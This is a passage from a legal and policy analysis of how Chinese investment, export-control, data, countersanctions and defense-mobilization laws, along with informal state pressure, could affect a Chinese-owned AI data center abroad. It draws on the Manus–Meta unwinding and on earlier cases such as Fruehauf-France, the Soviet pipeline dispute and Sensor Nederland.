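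China has since added a similar power to its border rules. Under regulations in force since September 15, 2026, officials may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens whose crimes abroad endanger national security may face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning. A Chinese engineer at the Malaysian data center who defied an instruction from Beijing might therefore be unable to leave China again after a trip home.

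### The order and the separation

The NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks issued the order. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to revoke the deal. The office gave no reasons. Zhou, a lawyer, plausibly infers that Beijing was worried about losing AI technology, data and engineers to an American competitor, and about a company moving abroad to avoid Chinese rules.

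Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own systems, and Benchmark and other investors had received their money. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. Before the order, the two sides had discussed concessions, such as the founders' departure.

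*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 11 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out. The founders were then seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August the Chinese business publication Caixin reported in *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) that the Chinese internet company Tencent and other former shareholders were buying Manus from Meta. The deal would reportedly give Tencent the largest stake, but not control, and value Manus at no less than the $2 billion Meta had paid.

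On September 1 Manus announced that it was formally independent again, with its founding team in charge. The parties therefore carried out the order, at least for ownership and daily operations. It is harder to establish whether Meta removed everything it had received, and its engineers keep what they learned.

The separation also affected users outside China. Manus told them it would delete some data from the period of the deal, so some had to back up their files and restore them later, and some temporarily lost access. Manus said it needed these steps to comply with regulations in "certain jurisdictions". Beijing's order interrupted a service run from Singapore, but only as a side effect of changing its owner. There is no report that Beijing told Manus to close or move back to China. Regulators reportedly assured the company that they would leave its operations alone once it had separated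 from Meta.

### Why Beijing treated the deal as an investment in China

An American company was buying a Singaporean one, so China needed a reason to call the purchase an investment in China. The rules are the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures of 2020, which UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* reproduces in English:

- Article 2 covers investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China.
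- Article 4 requires investors to report a deal in advance if it gives them control of a business in certain fields, including key technologies and important internet services.
- Article 9 lets the review office prohibit an investment that affects national security.
- Article 12 requires parties who have already invested to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

China's intervention probably relied mainly on the word "indirectly" in its rules for reviewing foreign investment. In Chambers's reconstruction of the reasoning, researchers in China created Manus, the Singapore company took over the same product and team, and Meta's purchase would have given a foreign company control of what began in China. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no company. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese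 business rather than the legal entity.

By December 2025 Manus had no customers in China and few staff there, and Meta was buying shares in a foreign company. Beijing Butterfly Effect was still registered in China, which gave officials something to review, but if that company had been their only concern, Meta could have given it up and kept the rest. Beijing instead made Meta give up the whole business, and so claimed a say over technology because engineers had developed it in China. The claim may not extend to a startup that Chinese emigrants founded abroad and that did no research in China, but the order contains no test that would settle this.

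Meta could not challenge the decision in a Chinese court, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes it final. But the written penalties are weak. Under Article 19 of the Measures, investors who fail to report a deal, deceive the reviewers or break the conditions of an approval can receive a bad credit record and face further restrictions from other agencies. The article does not mention investors who ignore a prohibition.

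Beijing had stronger means of pressure than the Measures. The founders were in China, and so was Tencent, whose cooperation made a buyback easier. China blocks Meta's apps, but Chinese advertisers provided roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. No one has shown that Beijing threatened that income, though Meta had reason to consider the possibility.

Other governments have also intervened in deals involving foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effect on the European market. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, nearly three years after ByteDance had bought the American app that became part of it. The connection with the United States was clearer in the TikTok case, since the company ByteDance had bought was American and had American users.

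### Technology that needs permission to leave

The commerce ministry also considered whether Manus had broken export controls, but it never announced a violation. These controls matter more than investment reviews for a data center that a Chinese parent already owns.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military goods, items with both civilian and military uses, and other goods, technologies and services that affect national security. Under Article 2, a controlled item is exported when it is sent out of China or when a Chinese citizen or company supplies it to a foreign person or organization. Article 12 requires a license to export listed items, and some unlisted ones if the exporter knows they could endanger national security. Article 44 provides for legal action against people and organizations outside China who break the law. Under Article 34, exporting without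 a license can bring a fine of five to ten times the value of the sale.

In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over certain foreign-made products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The claim was similar to the American one over foreign-made chips. China suspended the measure a month later as part of its trade truce with the United States.

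China has separate export rules for technology that is not military or dual-use. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Its legal basis is Article 18 of the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on trade in technology. The regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so giving technology to a company's own foreign subsidiary can count as an export.

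Item 96 of the catalogue covers information-processing technology, but its restrictions on speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces apply only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Chambers concludes that the public record does not show whether Manus's technology was covered. If it was, the founders might have needed a license when they moved the business to Singapore in 2025, as well as when they sold it.

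The government can also change the catalogue to affect a particular deal. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China added personalized recommendation technology to it. The change covered TikTok's recommendation system, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell it. The company said it would comply.

These controls could cover the software that the Chinese parent writes in Shenzhen for the Malaysian data center. If the government put the program that assigns work to the machines in the catalogue, the parent would need a license to send new versions to Malaysia. The machines would keep running on the old version, but its security flaws would not be fixed and it might not support newer chips. These problems would matter little at first but could drive customers away if the license were delayed for long.

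### Money for a foreign site

Under the NDRC's Order No. 11, in force since 2018, Chinese companies must get government approval to invest in projects abroad in sensitive countries or industries, and must register most other foreign projects. The commerce ministry's Order No. 3 of 2014 separately requires approval or registration. A Malaysian data center would probably need only registration, unless officials decided that it was sensitive.

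These rules may also have applied to Manus. The Beijing company could have needed the same clearance if it had contributed money, shares, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore company. The commerce ministry said it would assess this, among other matters, but announced no finding.

Order No. 11 also allows the NDRC to tell an investor to suspend or stop a project that it began without the required clearance. Banks are not allowed to process payments for such a project. The NDRC could use these powers to stop an expansion of the Malaysian site, because a parent company cannot buy the 10,000 chips it has promised to buy if its bank will not send the money.

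An established data center would survive longer without new funds from China, because it earns money from its tenants and could borrow from Malaysian banks. The cutoff would hurt it mainly when it had to replace its chips. Officials can stop a project for violating the investment rules, but they would have no ground to stop one that its parent had registered properly.

### Articles 24 to 26 of the Data Security Law

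Three articles of the Data Security Law, none of them about handing over data, could also affect computing abroad.

Article 24 sets up a security review, whose decision is final, of any data handling that affects or may affect national security. The article does not specify what reviewers may order. An engineer in Shenzhen who opens a Malaysian customer's file is handling data in China, so reviewers could order the parent to stop administering the site from China. If the subsidiary had no staff who could take over, the service would soon fail.

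China's treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi under its older system of cybersecurity reviews suggests how such an order might work. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores in China to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022. Cory describes the cybersecurity review system as a discretionary tool of state power, which fits Didi's experience. But the regulators were acting on an app used in China, so the case doesn't show that they could impose similar restrictions on service to customers in Malaysia.

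Article 25 places data under export control if it counts as a controlled item. Model weights are data under the law's broad definition, so China could require a license before a company sent a powerful model's weights to a foreign site. That would keep the model out of the Malaysian data center but would not affect other work there. China does not appear to have listed weights as a controlled item.

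Article 26 allows China to respond in kind when another country discriminates against it in investment or trade involving data and data technology. For example, if Malaysia barred Chinese cloud companies from government contracts, China could respond with its own restrictions, which the article does not specify.

### Countermeasures and the 2026 decrees

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is China's closest equivalent to American sanctions. Under Articles 3 and 4, the government may list people and organizations that help make or carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory against China. Article 6 lets it freeze their property in China, forbid organizations and individuals in China from dealing with them, and take "other necessary measures". Article 11 requires organizations and individuals in China to comply with these measures.

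If Beijing listed the Malaysian bank, the Chinese parent would have to stop dealing with it, and the parent's engineers could no longer lawfully help run the bank's account. The prohibition would not clearly bind the Malaysian subsidiary, because it is outside China. As with American sanctions, the subsidiary's location would matter only if it could serve the bank without the parent's help.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published two more sets of rules in April 2026. Decree No. 834 covers supply chain security, and Decree No. 835 covers what China calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the decrees mostly organize and extend powers China had developed since 2020.

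Decree 834 lets government departments restrict trade with foreign organizations that take discriminatory measures against Chinese supply chains (Mok 2026, *State Council, Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains*). A foreign data center operator that dropped Chinese suppliers under American pressure could lose access to other Chinese equipment, even if it had no Chinese owner. Many of the decree's other mechanisms apply only to sectors the government designates as critical (CMS, *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*).

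Decree 835 is more likely to keep a service running than to stop it. China Daily reports that the decree forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, the foreign measures it covers. Suppose the United States sanctioned a tenant of the Malaysian site and threatened to punish the Chinese parent for serving it. If Beijing had declared those sanctions improper, the parent could break Chinese law by closing the tenant's account. The commerce ministry has already issued its first order against complying with US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

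A Chinese commentary, CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), describes Decree 835 as China's first express affirmation of its own extraterritorial jurisdiction. That reading would help China answer a Malaysian protest. But a general claim to jurisdiction does not establish which orders an agency may give, so an official would still need a more specific power to close a data center.

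### No express power to close a data center abroad

None of these laws expressly lets a Chinese agency order the closure of a data center in another country. The power to stop an unapproved investment comes closest, but it applies to the Chinese investor, not the site. The phrase "other necessary measures" in the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might cover an order to a Chinese parent company, but only in response to foreign conduct. Chinese agencies also issue unpublished internal rules, so the absence of a published power doesn't prove that officials lack one.

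Beijing could still bring about a shutdown by stopping what the Malaysian site needs from China. How soon the site failed would depend on what it lost:

| What the parent withholds | Likely effect on the Malaysian site |
|---|---|
| Administrator accounts and remote staff | Service could fail within hours or days |
| Chinese engineers on site | Repairs slow down until local staff replace them |
| Software updates | Security and reliability decline over months |
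| New money | Expansion stops, and the chips become outdated over years |

Only cutting off remote administration would work quickly. To do this, an agency would probably have to rely on a data security review or ask the parent company to cooperate without citing a specific law. If the parent were state-owned, the government could use its power as shareholder to replace managers who refused.

American sanctions law is much clearer than Chinese law because it expressly lets a president forbid a company to serve a foreign customer. A Chinese parent company that received a similar demand could object that no published law expressly authorizes it, but it would have no independent court to hear the objection.

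### Instructions on chips and foreign computing

Chinese officials also steer companies without a published order, as they did with Nvidia's chips in 2025. That July the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, publicly summoned the company to explain possible security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that it contained a backdoor.

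The instructions to buyers were private. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign chips from early-stage projects. All three reports relied on unnamed sources.

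The reports are consistent with one another and with the public summons, so officials probably gave some instructions of this kind. It is less certain how the instructions were worded and whether they were firm bans or strong advice. Cory notes that the Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party body and a state regulator, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision is regulation or party policy. A company that depends on the agency's goodwill has little reason to ask which it is.

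The reported instructions covered purchases and data centers in China. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, and in November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Beijing had reason to tolerate this because the companies got better chips without buying them for use in China, but it also had reason to worry because they were working under foreign governments and on equipment subject to American rules.

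There seems to be no comparable public account of officials telling a Chinese company to stop training abroad or close a foreign data center. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the chip instructions became known only through leaks. Officials could give such an instruction by calling the parent company's headquarters. A parent that needed Beijing's permission for its next investment or export would probably obey, and its Malaysian tenants might be told only that it was leaving the market for commercial reasons.

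## Medical supplies bought abroad in 2020 and China's mobilization law

In January 2020, while hospitals in Wuhan were running short of masks, several Chinese property developers had their staff in Australia buy protective equipment and send it to China. This is the nearest Chinese parallel to the dispute over 3M's masks, because the companies used employees and money abroad to meet a national need at home. But no one has shown that a law or an official made them do it.

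### What the developers shipped

The best-documented shipments came from the Australian subsidiary of Greenland Group, a Shanghai-based developer. Greenland Australia's *MEDIA STATEMENT RE* (2020) lists what the company sent in late January and early February: 10,000 surgical masks, 68,000 gloves, 30,000 gowns, 1,800 thermometers, and smaller numbers of goggles and shoe covers.

Newspapers gave much larger figures. Asia Times (2020) reported that Greenland had confirmed buying three million masks and 500,000 pairs of gloves. China Daily (2020), repeating Australian reports, added 700,000 hazmat suits. Both said the goods came from Australia and other countries, so these are probably totals for the whole group. Other reports left out that detail, including Business Standard's *Chinese company shipped out millions of COVID-19 protection supplies from Australia*, which did note that the shipments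 were legal. If the subsidiary's figure is right, Australia supplied about one in 300 of the masks. However, the company had a reason to give a low number, and nobody seems to have published customs records that would settle the question.

Risland, another developer, sent a bigger cargo. MacroBusiness' *Angry China siphons medical supplies then shuts border* (2020) quotes the company's LinkedIn post, which described a chartered plane carrying 90 tons of supplies, including 100,000 protective coveralls and 900,000 pairs of gloves. The plane left Sydney and arrived in Wuhan on February 24. Asia Times reported that 90 tons left Perth on February 8, so either Risland sent two cargoes or one account has the wrong city and date.

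### Who asked for the masks

Greenland Australia says that its parent company started the drive and that it sent the goods to head office as a donation. An employee described a less voluntary effort to the Sydney Morning Herald, saying that managers told staff to put their normal work on hold and that Greenland offices worldwide did the same. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, quotes the employee as saying that "basically all employees" had to look for supplies. In both accounts, the request came from the parent company.

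The Sydney office of Poly, a state-run conglomerate, asked its "team" on January 25 to buy masks from local chemists, according to The Klaxon, a small Australian news site relaying the Herald. The Klaxon linked the message to a Communist Party call for worldwide action at the same time. The timing fits, but Wuhan had gone into lockdown two days earlier, and many people with relatives in China were sending masks without being told to. The reports don't cite any law. The Chinese embassy in Canberra called the coverage disinformation, according to SBS News' *Chinese embassy in Canberra angry at 'disinformation' targeting businesses during coronavirus crisis* (2020).

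The coverage also appeared at the end of March, when Australia was short of equipment. The China Story's *Reports that Chinese companies sending medical supplies to China in February* argues that this timing made ordinary exports look illicit.

State ownership doesn't explain who took part. *More property developers face backlash after shipping medical supplies to China* describes Greenland as state-owned and Risland as a private company controlled by a billionaire family. Risland may have acted out of goodwill, to please officials, or because someone asked it to, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

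Greenland's case shows that a parent company's instruction alone can change what a foreign subsidiary's staff do for weeks. But Greenland bought its masks on the open market and took nothing from a customer. Giving the AI developer's chips in Malaysia to a Chinese state laboratory would break a contract, so a local manager would have much more reason to object.

### Who can declare mobilization

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 provides for compelling companies to help in a national emergency. It allowed the government to mobilize civilians in a war or under "threats to national sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity and security", according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, which took effect on October 1 (China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law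 to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026)). Scholars told the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 that the revision mainly updated the law to reflect a decade of military reorganization (*中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026)). The newspaper also pointed to the war in Ukraine, where technology and industrial capacity have mattered as well as troops.

The Standing Committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. Library of Congress (2010) describes the same division of roles under the original law. Article 14 of the revised text, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), also lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission take the law's measures as needed if a direct threat requires an immediate response. They have to report to the Standing Committee at the same time, but they don't have to wait for its decision.

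According to 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*, the revision added "development interests" to the list of threats that justify mobilization. Officials could argue that an American embargo on AI chips threatens those interests, though mobilizing the country in response would be drastic. China does not appear to have declared mobilization since 2010, even during the pandemic, so the law's requisition power cannot explain the mask purchases.

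### Requisition, payment and penalties

After China declares mobilization, Article 63 of the revised law lets governments at county level and above take civilian resources if official stockpiles can't meet the need in time. The 2010 law mentioned only requisition (*zhengyong*), or temporary use. The revision added expropriation (*zhengshou*), which people generally understand to mean the owner doesn't get the property back.

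The addition worried Taiwanese companies with factories on the mainland. A Chinese government spokeswoman replied that both forms of taking have set legal conditions and procedures, according to 联合早报's *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*. That debate was about foreigners' property in China, not Chinese companies' property abroad.

Officials must register what they take and give the owner a receipt, according to a mobilization office in Nanjing that explained the revised law to residents (紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026)). They may not take people's homes, daily necessities, or what care homes need for their residents. They must return requisitioned property after use, restore anything they modified, and pay fair compensation for loss or damage. A separate statute limits compensation to "direct economic losses" (China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020)).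 An operator that lost its servers for six months could probably claim for worn-out equipment, but might get nothing for the business it lost when customers left.

Every organization and citizen has to accept a lawful requisition. Under the April 2026 draft of the revision, reproduced in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), if a company refuses or delays, the government first orders it to comply by a deadline. If it still doesn't comply, officials can force it to and may fine it. The draft doesn't specify an amount. Serious cases can lead to detention or prosecution under other laws. A press summary of the final version, Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război*, lists the same kinds of penalty.

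### Computing in the revised law

Article 49 is the closest Chinese equivalent to the priority power in the American Defense Production Act. After mobilization, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data, software and similar inputs for military research and production must put that work first. The list doesn't mention computing time, but it is open-ended, so officials could include it. The duty would fall on the Chinese parent, and the article doesn't specify which machines the parent must use. If a military laboratory needed more computing than the parent could provide in China, the parent could run the job in Malaysia.

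The article protects companies less than the American act does. It provides compensation for companies that carry out military research, production and repair, but doesn't clearly cover their suppliers. It also gives companies no immunity from lawsuits by customers whose work they delay.

Officials have said that they want mobilization to cover computing. Article 8 commits the state to developing mobilization forces in "emerging fields", which include artificial intelligence. In an interview, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), the Beijing law professor Li Weihai said that mobilization now extends to data support and computing-power scheduling, which means assigning jobs to available machines. The interview appeared on the Chinese military's news site and is good evidence of what the government intends, but the phrase "computing-power scheduling" doesn't appear in Articles 7, 8 or 49.

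Hoffman concludes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that companies from AI developers to infrastructure operators are subject to wartime planning. That seems right for their operations in China. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) goes further, claiming that Article 7 lets the state collect any mobilization-related data from any Chinese entity. But Article 7 only sets up a data support system and provides that the state collects such data "in accordance with law", so an agency would probably still need a specific power to demand it.

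In peacetime, the part of the law most likely to affect an AI company is Article 26, which requires companies to give accurate information when the state surveys resources it could mobilize. Years before any crisis, a cloud company might have to report how many chips it runs, though it is unclear whether it would have to count those in Malaysia.

### Whether the law covers property outside China

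No article in the April draft mentions property outside China, and accounts of the final version report no such addition. The American act expressly covers only the United States and its territories, so Chinese officials have more room to argue that their law reaches property abroad. An official could point out that the draft defines civilian resources as facilities and equipment that an organization "owns or uses", and that the parent uses the Malaysian machines every day.

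The law's procedures make that argument weak. County and higher governments carry out requisitions, and under Article 15 local governments organize mobilization within their own regions. The Malaysian site is outside all of those regions, so nobody there could register the machines or issue a receipt. The draft's emergency controls on telecommunications and information networks also apply only in areas where mobilization is under way.

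The duty of Chinese citizens to perform defense service is less clearly limited to people in China. It applies to men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, and includes supporting military operations. The draft exempts citizens who work for the United Nations if a treaty excuses them. That exemption would be less necessary if citizens living abroad were already free of the duty, though it could also be meant for UN staff in Beijing. A Chinese engineer in Malaysia therefore can't be sure that she is free of it.

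According to Datenna's summary, Article 60 of the final law also requires telecommunications and cybersecurity companies to provide defense service. This clearly covers China Telecom, one of the country's three main state-owned phone and internet companies. It might also cover Alibaba and ByteDance because of some of their businesses, but the article doesn't mention cloud computing.

### The transportation law's overseas clause

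China's legislature can write duties for companies abroad, as it did in the National Defense Transportation Law, in force since January 2017. The law requires Chinese companies in international transport, including their overseas offices, to help resupply Chinese ships, aircraft, vehicles and personnel on rescue missions, naval escorts and military operations that protect China's interests abroad. The state-owned shipping company Cosco had helped to supply Chinese naval patrols near Somalia before the law existed, so the requirement partly formalized an established practice.

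The transportation law covers railways, roads, shipping, aviation, pipelines and the post. A shipping company's office in Malaysia might have to find fuel and food for a Chinese navy ship, but a cloud company there has no similar duty to provide computing time. Even for shipping, the clause covers help with supplies and rest, and doesn't give the military control of the overseas office.

Computing seems to have no equivalent provision. The legislature could have added one when it revised the mobilization law in 2026, nine years after the transportation law took effect. A Chinese company could cite that omission to argue that the mobilization law does not cover its foreign data centers.

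### State ownership, party committees and special shares

In peacetime the Chinese government would more likely rely on its influence inside the parent company. Its everyday means of control differ a great deal between companies. Cory writes that the line between private company and state instrument in China is "a matter of political discretion rather than legal principle", which may be true in an extreme case.

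| | China Telecom | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners | The Chinese state | Public shareholders | Global investors, employees and the founder |
| Who chooses top managers | The Communist Party and the state | The company | The company |
| Role of the party committee | The board must hear its views before major decisions | No formal say over the board | No formal say over the board |
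| Special government share | Not needed | 1% of a media subsidiary | 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat |

The state owns China Telecom's parent group, which holds well over half of the listed company. The Communist Party's personnel system selects China Telecom's leaders and can move them between competitors. In August 2015 the chairmen of China Telecom and its rival China Unicom swapped jobs. A manager who hopes for another post has good reason to follow an instruction whether or not it has a legal basis. In October 2021 the US Federal Communications Commission revoked the American subsidiary's permission to operate, partly because it thought the company would have to comply with requests from the Chinese government.

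Party rules require any workplace with at least three party members to set up a party organization, and Chinese company law requires companies to support that organization's activities. In state-owned companies, the organization leads on major decisions. In private ones, its formal job is to promote party policy and make sure the company obeys the law. Alibaba and ByteDance both have party committees, but a committee without a vote on the board relies on managers to carry out its wishes.

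Special shares give the government a formal position in a private company at little cost. In 2021 an investment company controlled by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose an official who had worked on internet content. ByteDance says this subsidiary holds licenses for its Chinese apps and has no role in TikTok. In January 2023 a similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary.

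Neither share gives the government a vote in the firm's parent company, and both parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The Alibaba share appears to have no connection with the firm's cloud business, so it would not let the government redirect a foreign data center. Officials probably value it for information and for influence over online content.

The government can still put heavy pressure on private companies without owning them. In 2018, after regulators shut one of ByteDance's apps, its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to strengthen party work in the company. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within days officials had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2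 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. They had a legal case against Alibaba, but executives at other companies almost certainly noticed that the fine followed Ma's speech.

### Pressure on relatives and property

An executive who lives abroad, outside China's jurisdiction to enforce its laws, may still have parents, a home or savings in China that officials can use as leverage. In 2018 officials stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving China. Their father, a former bank manager wanted for fraud, had fled the country, and the siblings said the police were holding them to make him return. The siblings could not leave until September 2021.

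The Liu case was about an alleged crime, and there appears to be no public case in which China restricted someone's relatives to get computing capacity. But an executive weighing a request from Beijing would know that the Chinese government had kept Manus's founders in China during a business dispute.

This pressure works best on people with close ties to China. China Telecom usually fills its senior posts with Chinese citizens, many of them party members, who also face party discipline. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, was born in Taiwan and holds a Canadian passport. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, is Singaporean, but the company's other leaders include Chinese citizens. Both men could refuse with less personal risk than most of their colleagues, but their companies still have valuable businesses in China.

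### What an order for overseas computing would rest on

If officials in Beijing wanted 5,000 of the Malaysian site's chips to train a model for a state laboratory, they couldn't use requisition or Article 49 without a declaration of mobilization. The National Intelligence Law lets them take over equipment only for intelligence work, and the data laws don't provide for giving one customer's chips to another.

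If the parent company is state-owned, officials could use the state's rights as shareholder. The parent's managers would sign a contract with the laboratory and tell the engineers to free up computing capacity for it. China Telecom already runs a platform, called Xirang, that assigns jobs across data centers belonging to different companies in China, so its staff know how to do this kind of work. Officials wouldn't need to cite any statute, and the deal might look like an ordinary purchase.

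If the parent were Alibaba or ByteDance, Chinese officials would have to ask it to run their computing jobs. They could offer a good price or a favorable decision on another matter, and the company would know that the same government decides on its licenses and investigations. It would probably agree to a small job that fit into spare capacity. A job that forced out foreign tenants would do it much more harm, because customers elsewhere would learn that Beijing's projects came first.

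A mobilization order would give officials a legal basis to act, but mainly against the parent company. They could require it to serve a military project first and punish it for refusing. They could name the Malaysian machines in the order only if the law were read as applying abroad, and its text doesn't say that it does.

### How an executive abroad could refuse

The managing director of the Malaysian subsidiary could first ask for the instruction and its legal basis in writing. This might end the matter, because officials who prefer to work by telephone may not want a record. She could also insist that the subsidiary's board decide. Its directors owe their duties to the Malaysian company and would have to consider the cost of breaking its contracts.

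She would have another reason to refuse if the chips were American. If their export license limits who may use them, giving them to a Chinese state laboratory could end the supply of new ones. The parent company could cite Decree 835 in reply only if Beijing had declared the US export controls improper.

These arguments help only if headquarters needs her cooperation, so the subsidiary would have to control the administrator accounts itself and be able to cut off headquarters' access. The parent could still dismiss her, but it would then need a replacement willing to do what it asked.

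A Chinese citizen in the same job has fewer safe choices. She could say the site is full, delay the work on technical grounds, or resign, and any of these would be easier to explain in Beijing than an open refusal. If she refused openly, she might have to give up going home, and her relatives in China could still face questions from officials.

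## When the host country refuses

A local manager who defies headquarters is much more likely to succeed if a court or the government in the host country backs her. Host countries have backed local managers in disputes over American embargoes and, more recently, against a Chinese owner.

### An administrator for Fruehauf-France

In the mid-1960s the trailer maker Fruehauf-France agreed to supply trailers and other equipment to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export them to China. The United States was then embargoing China under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Most of Fruehauf-France's shares belonged to Americans connected with the Fruehauf company in Detroit. When US officials began to investigate the sale, these shareholders told Fruehauf-France to cancel it.

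Berliet refused to release the company and threatened to sue, according to Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Raoul Massardy, Fruehauf-France's president, resigned, and the French directors took the dispute to a commercial court. The American directors argued that the court had no authority to interfere in the company's management on behalf of a minority.

The court considered how cancellation would affect the company. Berliet accounted for 40% of its exports, the damages could exceed five million francs, and more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the business collapsed. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France and directed the company to complete the contract. In May 1965 the Paris appeal court upheld this, reasoning that judges should protect the company's own interests, even against its majority shareholders. The US Treasury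 took no action against the American parent because, in its view, the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

The French side therefore won, and the court never had to decide whether the embargo was lawful. The court's remedy worked because the factory and the workers were in France, so whoever ran the company could fill the order. A court-appointed administrator at the Malaysian data center would take over the subsidiary's contracts, staff and chips, but would not control the administrator accounts at the parent's headquarters.

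### The Soviet pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On June 22, 1982, he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. A French or Dutch company with an American parent then needed Washington's permission to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the equipment contained nothing American.

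The European Community, the EU's predecessor, set out its objections in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982). It relied on *Barcelona Traction* (1970), where the International Court of Justice found that states traditionally determine a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and its registered office. Under that test, the subsidiaries were European and the United States could not regulate them as its own nationals.

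The Community also rejected two other possible grounds for the American rules. It argued that Reagan could not rely on national security because he had used the foreign-policy section of the export law instead of the national-security section. It also saw no direct and substantial effects in the United States from European sales to the Soviet Union. It added that Congress itself had passed a law to stop American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

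Some European companies had promised in licensing contracts to follow American export rules. The Community answered that a private contract cannot give a government jurisdiction it otherwise lacks. Malaysia could make the same argument if the data center's operator had accepted American conditions when it bought its chips. The argument would support a diplomatic protest, but the United States could still block the operator's next shipment.

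Besides protesting, France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, to ship compressors for the pipeline, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to obey the American rules. The law journal article *Dresser Industries* recounts that Dresser-France defied the controls and that Washington then barred it from receiving American goods and technology. Writers about computer networks later reported that the parent had also cut the French company off from a database in Pittsburgh that it needed to prepare bids. If those accounts are right, this was an early case of a home state's order shutting off computer access in another country.

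In November 1982 Reagan lifted the controls. *Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2017) calls them a failure and says they most directly affected four of America's closest allies. The European governments got their compressors delivered, but they could not make the United States keep supplying Dresser-France.

### Sensor's geophones

A Dutch court rejected the pipeline rules in an ordinary contract dispute. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver because, as an American corporation's subsidiary, it had to respect the embargo, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*

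On September 17, 1982, the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay a daily penalty. According to the abstract of the published report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the court considered whether nationality, national security or effects in the United States could justify the American order. It decided that none of them could. Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States recognized it as one. Because the embargo had no basis in international law, it did not excuse Sensor from its contract.

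The ruling left Sensor facing a penalty at home if it obeyed Washington and possible American sanctions if it didn't. But a court order can help a subsidiary, because it shows the parent company's government that the subsidiary had no choice. The US Treasury had accepted a similar excuse from Fruehauf's American parent.

### Libya's deposits in London

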